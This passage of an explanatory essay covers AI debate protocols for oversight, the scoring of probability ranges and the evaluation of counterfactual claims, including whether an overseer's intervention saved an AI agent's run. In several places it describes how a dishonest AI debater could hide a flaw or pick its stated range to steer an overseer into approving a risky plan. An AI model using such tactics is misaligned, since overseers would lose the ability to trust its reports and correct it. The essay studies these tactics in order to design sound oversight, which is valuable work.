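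Bob's ten probabilities also have to fit the 0% he gives the whole claim. If he gave each of the ten claims 90% independently, they would all come out true in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the draws, and Alice would profit from having said that his 0% was too low. He avoids this by letting each probability depend on the earlier results. He gives the first claim 9/10. If it comes out true, he gives the second 8/9, and so on, down to 0 for the tenth if the first nine were all true. Once a claim comes out false, he gives all the later ones 100%. Every draw then contains exactly one false claim, which agrees with his 0%.

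Alice would have done better to admit that the number isn't prime. She would have collected the starting reward and kept it by saying "about right" in every round.

### Completeness and soundness

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Alice's total reward, V. Here d is the number of rounds before the final judgement, and ρ (rho) is the argument's stability factor, which measures how much small errors in the sub-claims can change the conclusion.

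Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn a reward. If she knows the right answer to every sub-claim and her argument has stability factor ρ, then whatever Bob does,

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

where E is the average over the random draws. A Bob who starts with a false probability has to abandon it at some point or defend it until the judge contradicts him. If he abandons it, his new numbers won't fit his old one, and Alice gains from the mismatch. The growing weights ensure that this gain outweighs anything she lost earlier.

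Soundness means that a dishonest Alice earns less. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing resources such that

E[V] < P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where the average is now also over questions, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. This holds even if her argument is unstable or hides a flaw that nobody can find.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, per question. An Alice who lies on a fifth of the questions earns at most about 0.0031 plus η. These bounds guarantee that honesty earns more if η is smaller than the difference between 0.0039 and 0.0031, which is less than a thousandth of the largest reward in the final round.

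"Comparable" resources can still mean a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, so developers would have to find one through training.

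The soundness result also assumes that Alice knows nothing that Bob couldn't work out. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the protocol in plainer language, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

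The July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the first version by measuring Bob's mistakes with marginal probabilities instead of conditional ones. A marginal probability is the chance that a sub-claim is true before anyone knows whether the others are true. In the prime-number example, all ten marginal probabilities are 90%, although Bob's conditional probabilities range from 0 to 100%.

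The difference matters when Bob's mistakes are correlated. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, and Bob gives the first a 90% chance. He says the other nine are certainly true if the first is true, and certainly false if it is false. His conditional probabilities after a false first claim are as wrong as they can be, but the first claim comes out false in only a tenth of the draws. His marginal probabilities are each just ten points too low. Yet all ten claims come out false together in a tenth of the draws, so even a conclusion that needs only one of them to be true fails in a tenth of the draws.

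### Stability

An argument has stability factor ρ if errors of up to ε in the marginal probabilities of its sub-claims can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the sensitivity analysis in scientific reviews, where researchers drop each study in turn and measure how much the overall conclusion changes. A review of twenty studies would have a stability factor of 4 if at least five of them had to be wrong to overturn its conclusion. Suppose Bob lowers his probability for each study by five points. He lowers the conclusion's probability the most by sorting the studies into four groups of five and giving each group a 5% chance of being entirely wrong. The conclusion then fails 4 × 5% = 20% of the time.

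Now suppose a forecast needs all twenty of its steps to hold. Bob can defeat it by making exactly one step fail, with a 5% chance for each step. He has again lowered each step's probability by only five points, but the forecast now fails 20 × 5% = 100% of the time, so its stability factor is 20.

| | Review of 20 studies | Forecast with 20 necessary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Failures needed to overturn the conclusion | 5 | 1 |
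| Stability factor | 4 | 20 |
| Largest effect of five-point errors | 20 points | 100 points |
| Rough number of debates before training can tell honesty from lying (three rounds) | 4³ = 64 | 20³ = 8,000 |
| The same number if Bob attacks sub-claims at random | 20³ = 8,000 | 20³ = 8,000 |

For the twenty-step forecast, the protocol is therefore no more efficient than a Bob who guesses where the flaw is.

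The prime-number example shows why. Suppose Alice's number really is prime, and a dishonest Bob says that it isn't. He can still give each of her ten claims 90%, as he did when one of them was false. If Alice knows that all ten are true, she can keep saying "too low". But after three rounds of splitting, Bob gives the last claim 99.9%, and when the judge confirms it she gains only 0.001. Spreading his doubt across many claims protects Bob against a hidden flaw, and it works almost as well against a sound argument that needs every part to be true.

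Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, made a similar objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She pointed out that stability rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She also thought the protocol did not solve the original examples of obfuscation and should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Irving agreed with that assessment. They were discussing the 2025 definition of stability, which required errors to shrink between the sub-claims and the conclusion. The 2026 version lets errors grow, but the reward for honesty shrinks as they do.

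Alice can make an argument more stable if she has independent evidence. If she offers three independent reasons, each 90% likely to be sound, and any two would be enough, her conclusion holds with probability 97%. The protocol doesn't check that the reasons are independent, so someone has to. In the debate about rentosertib, Alice might cite both the improvement in lung capacity and the fact that it grew with the dose. Both findings come from the same 71 patients, so the same chance variation could explain both.

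Many long-range forecasts are more like the twenty-step scenario than the review of twenty studies. The exceptions are forecasts that could come true in several separate ways, or that several unrelated methods support.

### A first experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. They used small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. A stronger model checked the final claims in place of the human judge. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, in line with the theoretical advice to let the estimator adapt to the prover.

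Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Its sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the protocol, but they argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. That is hard to accept from this evidence, because the models were far weaker than current ones, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The debates also contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test the problem that the protocol addresses.

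The way the estimator was trained is a further difficulty for forecasts. Its probabilities were scored against the stronger model's verdict on each sub-claim, which the stronger model could give because the answers were in the passage. If Alice's sub-claims are about 2030, nobody can supply those verdicts.

### What the final judgement measures

The theory assumes the final judgement is correct. This is reasonable for the large number, since the last claim is that one particular number doesn't divide it, and the judge can do the division. In a debate about a forecast, the last claim has to be small enough for the judge to decide before the event happens.

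If that last claim is "the trial will succeed", the judge can only guess. Alice doesn't know the answer either, so the completeness result doesn't apply, and she may get no reward for an honest answer.

The debaters could instead end on a question about present evidence, such as whether a difference of 118.7 millilitres between groups of about 18 patients makes a real effect more likely than not. The judge can answer that today, and Alice may know what a careful judge would say. But the reward then depends on the judge's opinion of a small trial, so Bob gets the most reward by predicting that opinion, whether or not the drug works.

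For a forecast, the guarantee covers the steps between the judge's opinions and the overall probability. If the argument is stable, the protocol rewards Alice for giving the answer the judge would reach by considering every small claim and combining the results by the agreed rule. This is useful because no judge has time to do that, and it prevents Alice from profiting by burying a mistake among hundreds of claims. The guarantee doesn't make the judge's opinions accurate. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works if the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

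A consistent bias could even give Alice an advantage. Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who find any claim with a positive tone probable. Alice could then ask about "patients will benefit from this drug" and "regulators will spare patients a useless drug", and the judge would accept both. Bob must either predict this and contradict himself or give consistent probabilities, one of which the judge will disagree with, and Alice can benefit either way. Irving replied that this kind of bias can cause errors even without debate, since a judge who examined every claim in full would also reach the wrong answer.

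Developers could measure some of these biases without waiting for 2030. Many earlier drugs looked promising in small trials and have since been tested in larger ones. Judges could see only the early results and say whether each drug's effect is real. If they say yes for far more drugs than showed an effect in the larger trials, Bob has a reason to discount their opinion of rentosertib, and he can show them this comparison during the debate.

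## Probability ranges instead of single numbers

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives one probability at each step. When the evidence is a trial of 71 patients, a debater might prefer to give a range for the probability of approval, such as "between 10% and 30%". This differs from an interval for a quantity, such as "pandemics will kill between 2 and 4 million people by 2050", which would be wrong if they killed 5 million. No outcome can show that a 10–30% chance of approval was wrong.

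People state probability ranges for different reasons. *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* (Mitchell and Ferro) considers weather offices that calculate an exact chance of rain but publish a range such as "10–20%". *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) considers a forecaster who has no exact number, perhaps because different weather stations suggest anything from 50% to 70%. A range is fairly easy to score when it is a rounded version of an exact number, but not when the forecaster is really undecided.

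### What an opponent can attack

Suppose Alice gives the incumbent a 60–80% chance of winning. She looked at 20 past incumbents with a similar lead. Eight of the earlier ten won, but only six of the later ten did. Bob can challenge her range with evidence that points outside it. If unemployment is rising, and only two of five incumbents in that position won, he has a modest case for going below 60%.

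He can also argue that a range is too wide. If Alice had said 20–95%, he could ask which reasonable choice of past elections gives 20%. If she couldn't name one, the judge would have grounds to raise the bottom of her range.

No evidence can refute a range of 0–100%, but it gives the judge no information. A range of 69–71% is informative, but Bob can discredit it by showing that 65% is just as reasonable. How wide a range an overseer can use depends on the decision. An overseer who rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of disaster can act on a range of 1–3% or 10–30%, but not on 1–30%, which may be the narrowest range the evidence supports.

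Alice has a reason to state a range of 0–100% if she thinks Bob knows more than she does. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show this with a betting game in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. Alice's range of 10–30% commits her to paying 0.10 for a ticket that returns 1.00 if the event happens, and to selling such a ticket for 0.30. If Bob knows that the event will happen, he buys at 0.30 and gains 0.70. If he knows that it won't, he sells at 0.10 and keeps the money. Alice can avoid any loss by stating 0–100%, but that range says nothing about how likely she thinks the event is. If the rules demanded a single price for both buying and selling, her best choice against Bob would be to exaggerate, stating 100% if she thought the event more likely than not and 0% if she thought it less likely.

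### Scoring an interval for a quantity

Intervals for quantities are easier to reward, because the outcome falls either inside or outside them. The usual method is the interval score, a penalty that combines an interval's width with the size of any miss. If a forecaster states an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome x with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from x to the interval),

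where the distance is zero if x falls inside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20. With invented forecasts of pandemic deaths, the penalties are as follows.

| 90% interval (millions) | Penalty if 3 million die | Penalty if 5 million die |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 + 20 × 1 = 22 |
| Bob: 1 to 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 |

The score is proper. If Alice raises the top of her interval by a small amount, she adds that amount to her penalty for certain, but takes off 20 times as much if the death toll turns out to be above the interval. This lowers her expected penalty as long as she thinks there is more than a 5% chance of a toll that high. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom, so she does best with an interval that leaves a 5% chance on each side.

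Counting how often outcomes fall inside a forecaster's intervals is a weak test. A forecaster could give intervals that are far too wide nine times out of ten and far too narrow the tenth time, and about 90% of outcomes would still fall inside. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) splits the interval score into components to check more than this overall frequency.

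The same formula works badly for probability ranges because it rewards uninformative answers. The outcome counts as 1 or 0, so a range of 10–30% misses either way. Its penalty is 0.2 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.2 if the event happens and 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.2 if it doesn't. The penalty for a range of 0–100% is always 1. Alice's best answer would therefore be 0–100% for any event she considers between 5% and 95% likely.

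### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

Changing the scoring formula doesn't solve the problem. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a version of the Brier score for forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they proved that no score for such forecasts can be strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalised this theorem slightly in *Scoring imprecise credences*, and Singh and colleagues prove a similar result. The Brier score shows why this result holds.

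Suppose Alice believes that the chance of rain is somewhere from 50% to 70%, and Bob believes that it is exactly 60%. For Alice to have no incentive to misreport her belief, the expected penalty for "50–70%" must be no higher than for "60%", whichever probability in her range is right, including 60%. For Bob to have no such incentive, the expected penalty for "60%" must be no higher than for "50–70%" when the chance is 60%. So the two reports must have the same expected penalty when the chance is 60%. By the same reasoning, the range must have the same expected penalty as any other single probability in it when that probability is right.

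An honest single forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.21 at 70%. The range has one penalty for rain and another for no rain, so its expected penalty changes linearly with the chance of rain. A straight line through 0.25 at 50% and 0.21 at 70% passes through 0.23 at 60%, so Bob, who believes the chance is 60%, would expect a lower penalty for saying "50–70%" than for saying "60%".

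Every strictly proper score for single numbers has such a curve. The line and the curve agree for every range, including 0–100%, only if the curve is straight everywhere, and then the score no longer rewards accuracy. Singh and colleagues prove that if honesty never scores worse than lying, the score must give every forecast the same result.

If developers score a probability range by its midpoint, Alice gets the same penalty for 50–70%, 40–80% and exactly 60%, so she has no reason to report the width truthfully. If they also penalize width, she scores better by giving a single number she doesn't believe in.

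Singh and colleagues get around the theorem with a random draw. After Alice reports her range, the decision-maker picks a random point in it, acts on that number, and gives her a share of the benefit. If the point is a quarter of the way up a range of 50–70%, for example, the decision-maker acts on 55%. Alice knows how the point is picked but not which point it will be. If she applies the same draw to her own belief, treating it as 55% in this case, then only an honest report will match her belief for every possible draw. This assumption is demanding. If she instead settles on the middle of her range, she does better to report exactly 60%, so that the draw can't change the number.

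Rounded numbers avoid the problem, because the forecaster has an exact belief and only has to choose the category that contains it. Mitchell and Ferro show that scoring the midpoint with the Brier score is proper only if the categories are equally wide. Suppose the lowest two categories are 0–10% and 10–50%, with midpoints of 5% and 30%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 15% should choose 10–50%, but 15% is closer to 5% than to 30%, so 0–10% has the better expected score. Mitchell and Ferro's correction subtracts 0.0375 from the penalty for choosing 10–50%, which makes the expected scores equal at the categories' shared boundary of 10%.

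All these methods need an outcome. The theorem also covers only scores that depend solely on the report and the outcome. A judge who asks Alice to justify each end of her range isn't using such a score, so they can reward a wide range in one debate and reject it in another. The reward then depends on how well the judge assesses Alice's reasons.

### The case for ranges

The best argument for ranges is that the evidence may not support one specific number. A debater might give a 50% probability both to a fair coin landing heads and to a war before 2060, but the first figure comes from a well-understood process and the second may be little more than a guess. Ranges let the judge see this difference. Bounds on causal claims have a similar purpose.

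Demanding a single number can also distort the answer. Schervish and colleagues consider a very cautious forecaster who has a range of probabilities and reports the number with the best worst-case expected score across that range. Under the Brier score, this is the number in her range closest to 50%, so she says 30% if she thinks a disaster is 10–30% likely, and 70% if she thinks it is 70–90% likely. Under another proper score they examine, such forecasts move towards about 58% instead, so her answer can depend on the scoring rule as well as the evidence.

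They suggest recovering the range by finding every single-number forecast she would consider acceptable. The result depends on what "acceptable" means. Suppose one theory gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 40%, and she can't choose between them. If an acceptable forecast must be the best one under at least one theory, the method returns only 20% and 40%. If the only requirement is that no alternative is better under both theories, it returns everything from 20% to 40%.

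Defenders of single numbers reply that someone unsure about a probability should average the possibilities. If every value from 10% to 30% is equally likely to be right, the event has a 20% chance. But "equally likely" is a further claim, and Alice may have no evidence for it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can hold a range without settling on a single number. James Joyce holds that rational beliefs are those that aim at accuracy and that ranges can represent them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the 2012 theorem to argue that these views can't both be right. A judge's practical concern is how much information a range loses.

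### What rounding costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made vaguer. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into categories that matched common ways of expressing uncertainty, such as "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, which divide the scale into three. They then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened.

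| Categories | All forecasters: average (median) loss | Superforecasters: average (median) loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal, from US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two equal | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by such a large percentage partly because the scores were very good to begin with. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to two categories turns the 2% into 25% and the score into 0.0625. Rounding matters much less near the middle of the scale. With seven equal categories, it worsened the superforecasters' scores by an average of 85.8% on their most extreme forecasts but by only 1.8% on those between 43% and 56%.

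Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal categories a person could divide the probability scale into before finer distinctions stopped clearly improving accuracy. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 categories, or steps of about nine percentage points. Forecasters with more practice or an hour's training in probability tended to make finer useful distinctions, while education and numeracy made little difference.

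Describing a probability in vague words can mislead people about how likely something is. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging.

The evidence against ranges is weaker. Friedman and colleagues rounded exact forecasts to fixed categories afterwards. A debater who chooses her own range can say 1–3%, which loses almost no information. The forecasters were also willing to name a number, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone has no single number to give. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and nobody knows whether the difference between 60% and 70% means anything for an event in 2060. A reasonable compromise for a debate is to ask for a range and a best single estimate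 within it, and to score the estimate if the question ever resolves.

### Arguing only about the difference

Ranges could also shorten a debate if each debater stated one and they argued only about the parts that don't overlap. This rule is only an illustration, and none of these studies proposes it. In the debate about rentosertib, if Alice said 55–80% and Bob said 30–60%, they would both accept 55–60%, so Alice would have to justify going above 60% and Bob going below 55%.

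Alice's estimate of 80% requires about a 90% chance that the trial succeeds and about a 90% chance that approval then follows in time. Bob points to the tight schedule and the 45% of programmes that fail in Phase III, and the judge lowers the top of the range to 70%. Alice replies that past success rates alone give about a 50% chance of eventual approval, and that the benefit grew with the dose. The judge raises the bottom of the range to 40%. The debate ends at 40–70%, which rules out the more extreme figures but doesn't settle the original disagreement between 40% and 70%. That is enough for a hospital that would start preparing for the drug at any chance above 35%. If both debaters had started above 35%, the hospital wouldn't have needed a debate.

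The rule fails when the debaters share a mistake. If two copies of a model both estimate 60–80%, they have nothing to debate, even if the evidence supports 40%.

A dishonest debater can also exploit an honest opponent's uncertainty. Suppose Alice wants the overseer to approve a plan that she privately thinks has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. Bob honestly says 5–40%. Alice says 1–8%, so neither disputes the range from 5% to 8%. If neither can persuade the judge to leave that range, the verdict is 5–8%, far below the 30% Alice believes.

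The judge could instead keep every disputed part of the range until someone discredits it. The verdict would then start at 1–40%, and Alice would have to argue for lowering the upper end. But a debater who wanted to prevent any decision could open with 0–100%, and the opponent would have to discredit every part of that range that the evidence doesn't support.

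## Counterfactual claims about what would have happened

Most forecasts eventually resolve, but a counterfactual never does, because events take only one course. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference*, part of an online textbook, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live for four more years with the standard treatment but only one with a new kind of surgery. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors see her live for four years and never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery. Another patient's surgery gives them some evidence, but that patient may respond differently than Joyce would have.

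Alice and Bob can still argue about a claim like this, but they first have to agree on what would make it true.

### Nearest worlds and causal models

Suppose Alice says that 100,000 fewer Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 if their government had mandated masks. Most philosophers would interpret this as Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed. As Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* summarises it, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Alice is right if the death toll is 100,000 lower in the worlds that have a mandate and otherwise differ least from ours.

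The debaters would then argue about similarity. Alice imagines the same government issuing one more order. Bob replies that this government would never have issued it, so the smallest realistic change is a different government, which would also have handled testing differently. The two worlds could have very different death tolls, and no data can show which is more like ours. Hájek thinks the words "most" and "similar" both cause structural problems for the account.

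Judea Pearl's account uses a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each quantity depends on others. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tests language models on Pearl's method with short computer programs. Suppose a program calculates y = 2x + r, where r is hidden. Someone ran it with x = 1 and got y = 5. To find what x = 3 would have given:

1. Work out the hidden value from what happened: r = 5 − 2 = 3.
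2. Change x to 3 and leave r alone.
3. Calculate the new result: y = 6 + 3 = 9.

For the claim about masks, the debaters would use the actual death toll to estimate conditions such as how careful people were being. They would then switch the mandate on in their model, without asking what could have led to it, and calculate a new toll. Bob can't assume a different government, because only the mandate changes. He can dispute the equations, such as how many people obey a mandate or how much masks reduce infection. Researchers can study both, so this account gives the judge more to check. The judge still has to trust the model, and two models can fit the same data but give different counterfactuals.

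In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek also argues that nearly all counterfactuals are false. A 2007 blog post of the same title sets out the argument in two steps. If B might not have happened, it is false that B would have happened. If there was any chance of B not happening, however small, B might not have happened. By this reasoning, it is false that 100,000 fewer people would have died with a mandate, because a chance mutation might have made the virus deadlier.

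Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, replies that there may be facts about what would have happened that nobody can observe and that don't depend on any other facts. Alice's claim could then be true even though chance was involved. The judge doesn't have to settle whether such facts exist. If a small chance of failure were enough to defeat a counterfactual, Bob could use the same objection against all of them. Alice can avoid the objection by saying that a mandate would have had a 60% chance of saving at least 100,000 people, and they can then debate whether 60% is right.

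### What a drug trial can refute

Suppose that in a large randomized trial, 70% of patients who get a drug recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. One treated patient has recovered, and Alice says there is a 95% chance that this patient would not have recovered without the drug.

There are four types of patient, and nobody can observe which type a patient is. The table shows two populations of 100 patients, either of which would produce the trial's results.

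| Type of patient | Drug harms nobody | Drug harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40 | 10 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 30 | 60 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| Recovers neither way | 30 | 0 |
| **Total who recover with the drug** | 70 | 70 |
| **Total who recover without it** | 40 | 40 |

Let a be the share of patients who recover with or without the drug. Then a share of 0.7 − a recover only with the drug, and 0.4 − a recover only without it. Neither share can be negative, so a is at most 0.4. It is also at least 0.1, because 70% and 40% add up to 110%, so at least 10% of patients must be in both groups. Between 30% and 60% of all patients therefore need the drug to recover.

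Random assignment gives the treated group the same mix of types, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. Since 70% of the treated patients recovered, the chance that one of them needed the drug is between

(0.7 − 0.4) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 43% and 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 86%.

Bob can refute Alice's 95%, because no mix of the four types gives both that figure and the trial's results. He could refute 30% in the same way, but not 50% or 80%. A trial with a million patients would measure the 70% and the 40% more precisely, but it couldn't show how the same patient would have done both with and without the drug. Tian and Pearl (2000) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* that such bounds are sharp, meaning data of this kind can't narrow them without further assumptions.

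One such assumption is that the drug never prevents a recovery. This leaves only the population in the table's first column, so the answer is exactly 43%. Alice and Bob could then argue about whether the drug ever does harm, and evidence about its side effects would help the judge decide.

*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) shows that more detailed data can also narrow the range. Suppose half the patients had a severe form of the disease, and 60% of them recovered with the drug and none without it. Among the patients with a mild form, 80% recovered whether or not they got the drug. The overall rates are still 70% and 40%. But a severely ill patient who recovered must have needed the drug, while the same calculation puts the chance that a mildly ill patient who took the drug and recovered needed it between 0% and 25%. If the judge doesn't know how ill the patient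 was, the range is 43–57%, so Bob can now refute a claim of 80%.

*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a general formula for sharp bounds with any number of treatments and outcomes, such as several doses and degrees of recovery.

### How people judge what would have happened

Few historical counterfactuals have even this much data behind them, and experts tend to judge them to suit their own views. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history might have gone differently. They tended to reject the alternative outcome as a real possibility when it threatened their preferred theory. But when their own forecasts had failed, they were more willing to accept that events had nearly gone the other way. For example, someone who had forecast that the Soviet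 Communist Party would keep power could say that the coup of August 1991 almost succeeded. Both habits were strongest in experts who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions.

These studies show that experts applied different standards to different counterfactuals, but they don't show which counterfactuals were wrong. The coup may really have come close to succeeding. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock compares counterfactual arguments to a clinical trial in which the researchers make up the results for the control group.

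To test the accuracy of counterfactual claims, researchers need a world they can rerun. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme for the US intelligence agencies, used simulations, including one in which computer-controlled civilisations played the strategy game Civilization V against each other. According to Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*, forecasters read a report on a game in which the Inca had become by far the strongest power after 500 turns. They then estimated how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had rerun the game many times with that change. The forecasters could study 50 ordinary games but could not test changes themselves.

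Four teams took part in the first round. A team of thirty superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations and was 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. Researchers at Raytheon BBN selected another team from public volunteers by testing them, and gave its members an eight-step procedure. That team was 0.37 standard deviations more accurate than the students. The fourth team did about as well as the students. In a simulated pandemic, the superforecasters also beat epidemiologists who had been advising them.

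This is encouraging, but Quartz reported the results before the researchers had published any. The two best teams had also selected their members, so it is unclear how much their methods helped. Skill at related tasks did not always predict accuracy. Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V very well forecast it poorly. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes a later test with teams of three. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about what actually happened made the teams' counterfactual answers very slightly worse.

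Rerunning a game many times shows how much a dry river hurts the Inca on average. A historian asks what would have happened in the game in the report if every other piece of luck had stayed the same, and the reruns don't show that. Similarly, the drug trial gives the two recovery rates but not what would have happened to any one patient.

### Language models in worlds that can be rerun

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested language models in a similar way in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They saved games of Freeciv, a free strategy game, at turn 60. They then changed one thing in a copy of each game, either giving a civilisation 500 gold or making it a republic, and let the game continue. All nine models in the comparison forecast the changed games better, on average, when told about the change.

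Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with 11 kinds of change in 475 Freeciv worlds. They also made placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect. Their main score is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects) ÷ (total size of the real effects).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and the model predicts 25, that prediction scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

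Nine of the 11 models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better to predict that nothing would change. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they exaggerated its size and changed their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes. A system with a manual of the game's rules and other tools scored 0.13. Randomness in the game limits even a forecaster who knows the game's complete current state to about 0.39. If models exaggerate similarly in debates, a judge should be suspicious when a debater says that one small difference would have changed everything.

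In both tests, the models forecast the effect of a change without seeing how the unchanged game turned out. With a true counterfactual, people know what actually happened and can learn from it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies AI systems that predict the results of physical actions, and proves that training on what actually happened is not enough for them to answer counterfactuals on their own, however much data they have. But in some settings a simple correction works. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 100 metres at full power and 70 metres at lower power. At full power it actually travels only 80 metres, because of a current that the model can't see. The estimate for lower power is then

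80 + (70 − 100) = 50 metres.

On four simulators, the models explained 86–96% of the variation in counterfactual outcomes with this correction, up from 38–46% without it. The correction works when the hidden disturbance and the action affect the result separately, as when the current slows the boat by about the same amount at either power. That would be an unsafe assumption for a drug that helps some patients and harms others.

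### "Without my intervention the system would have failed"

Suppose an overseer stops an AI agent from issuing a refund and substitutes a different action. The agent then completes its task. The overseer says the agent would have failed without this intervention.

A convincing account of the agent's mistake is weak evidence for this claim. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises the common practice of having a person or a model read the record of a failed run and name the cause. It cites a study in which agents often failed to check their work "even in successful runs". So if the overseer points out that the agent skipped a check, Bob can ask how often agents skip that check and still succeed. The agent might also have noticed its mistake later.

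Better evidence comes from restoring the system to its state just before the intervention and letting the agent continue from there. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office for an online shop. They replaced one of the agent's actions and let the same agent continue five times. They also let it continue five times from its original action, then subtracted the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement. This removes the credit for successes that would have happened anyway.

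Their replays show that a single run is weak evidence. Of the 65 runs that originally succeeded, only 41 succeeded in at least four of five replays from the agent's own action. Failures were more stable, partly because the researchers had kept only tasks that the agent failed repeatedly. Of the 78 runs that originally failed, 62 succeeded in at most one of five replays.

Suppose that, over many replays, 70% succeed with the overseer's action and 40% with the agent's own. For a run that did succeed after the intervention, the chance that the intervention was necessary is between 43% and 86%, as in the drug trial. If only 3% succeed with the agent's own action, the range is 96–100%, which leaves Bob little room to argue that the run would have succeeded anyway. Showing that the rate is this low takes more than a handful of replays, because an agent that succeeds 45% of the time will still fail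 five times in a row about one time in 20.

Replays can also reuse the original run's random draws. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a method that does this when replaying a language-model agent with a different instruction. Over 100 test cases, it came closer to the true counterfactual measurements than a method with access to the real system. This kind of replay is a closer match for the overseer's claim, which is about a single run rather than an average.

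An overseer's skill at explaining failures is weak evidence that its intervention helped. Canale and Soulis also had models supervise live runs without knowing which would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at finding a repair after a failure but was the weakest of the five live supervisors.

Outside a simulation, nobody can rerun events as if an email had never been sent. But the overseer's claim may depend on facts about the actual run that nobody has checked yet. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg et al., 2025) suggests that historians predict what sealed documents contain before archives release them. Alice and Bob could do the same with the system's logs. If Alice says that the refund would have gone through, they can each forecast whether the logs will show a spending limit that would have blocked it. If the logs show one, Bob has refuted an assumption that her counterfactual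 depends on.

They could also compare the run with similar ones in which nobody intervened. This comparison can mislead, because overseers intervene when a run looks likely to fail, so the runs they leave alone are probably safer. Where a failure would do little harm, developers could ignore a random half of the interventions the overseer requests. This randomised trial of the overseer would give the two success rates that Bob needs to test the claim. Nobody should run such a trial when a failure could be catastrophic, so for the most important interventions a judge may have to rely on simulations and logs.

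## Forecasts of what a policy would do

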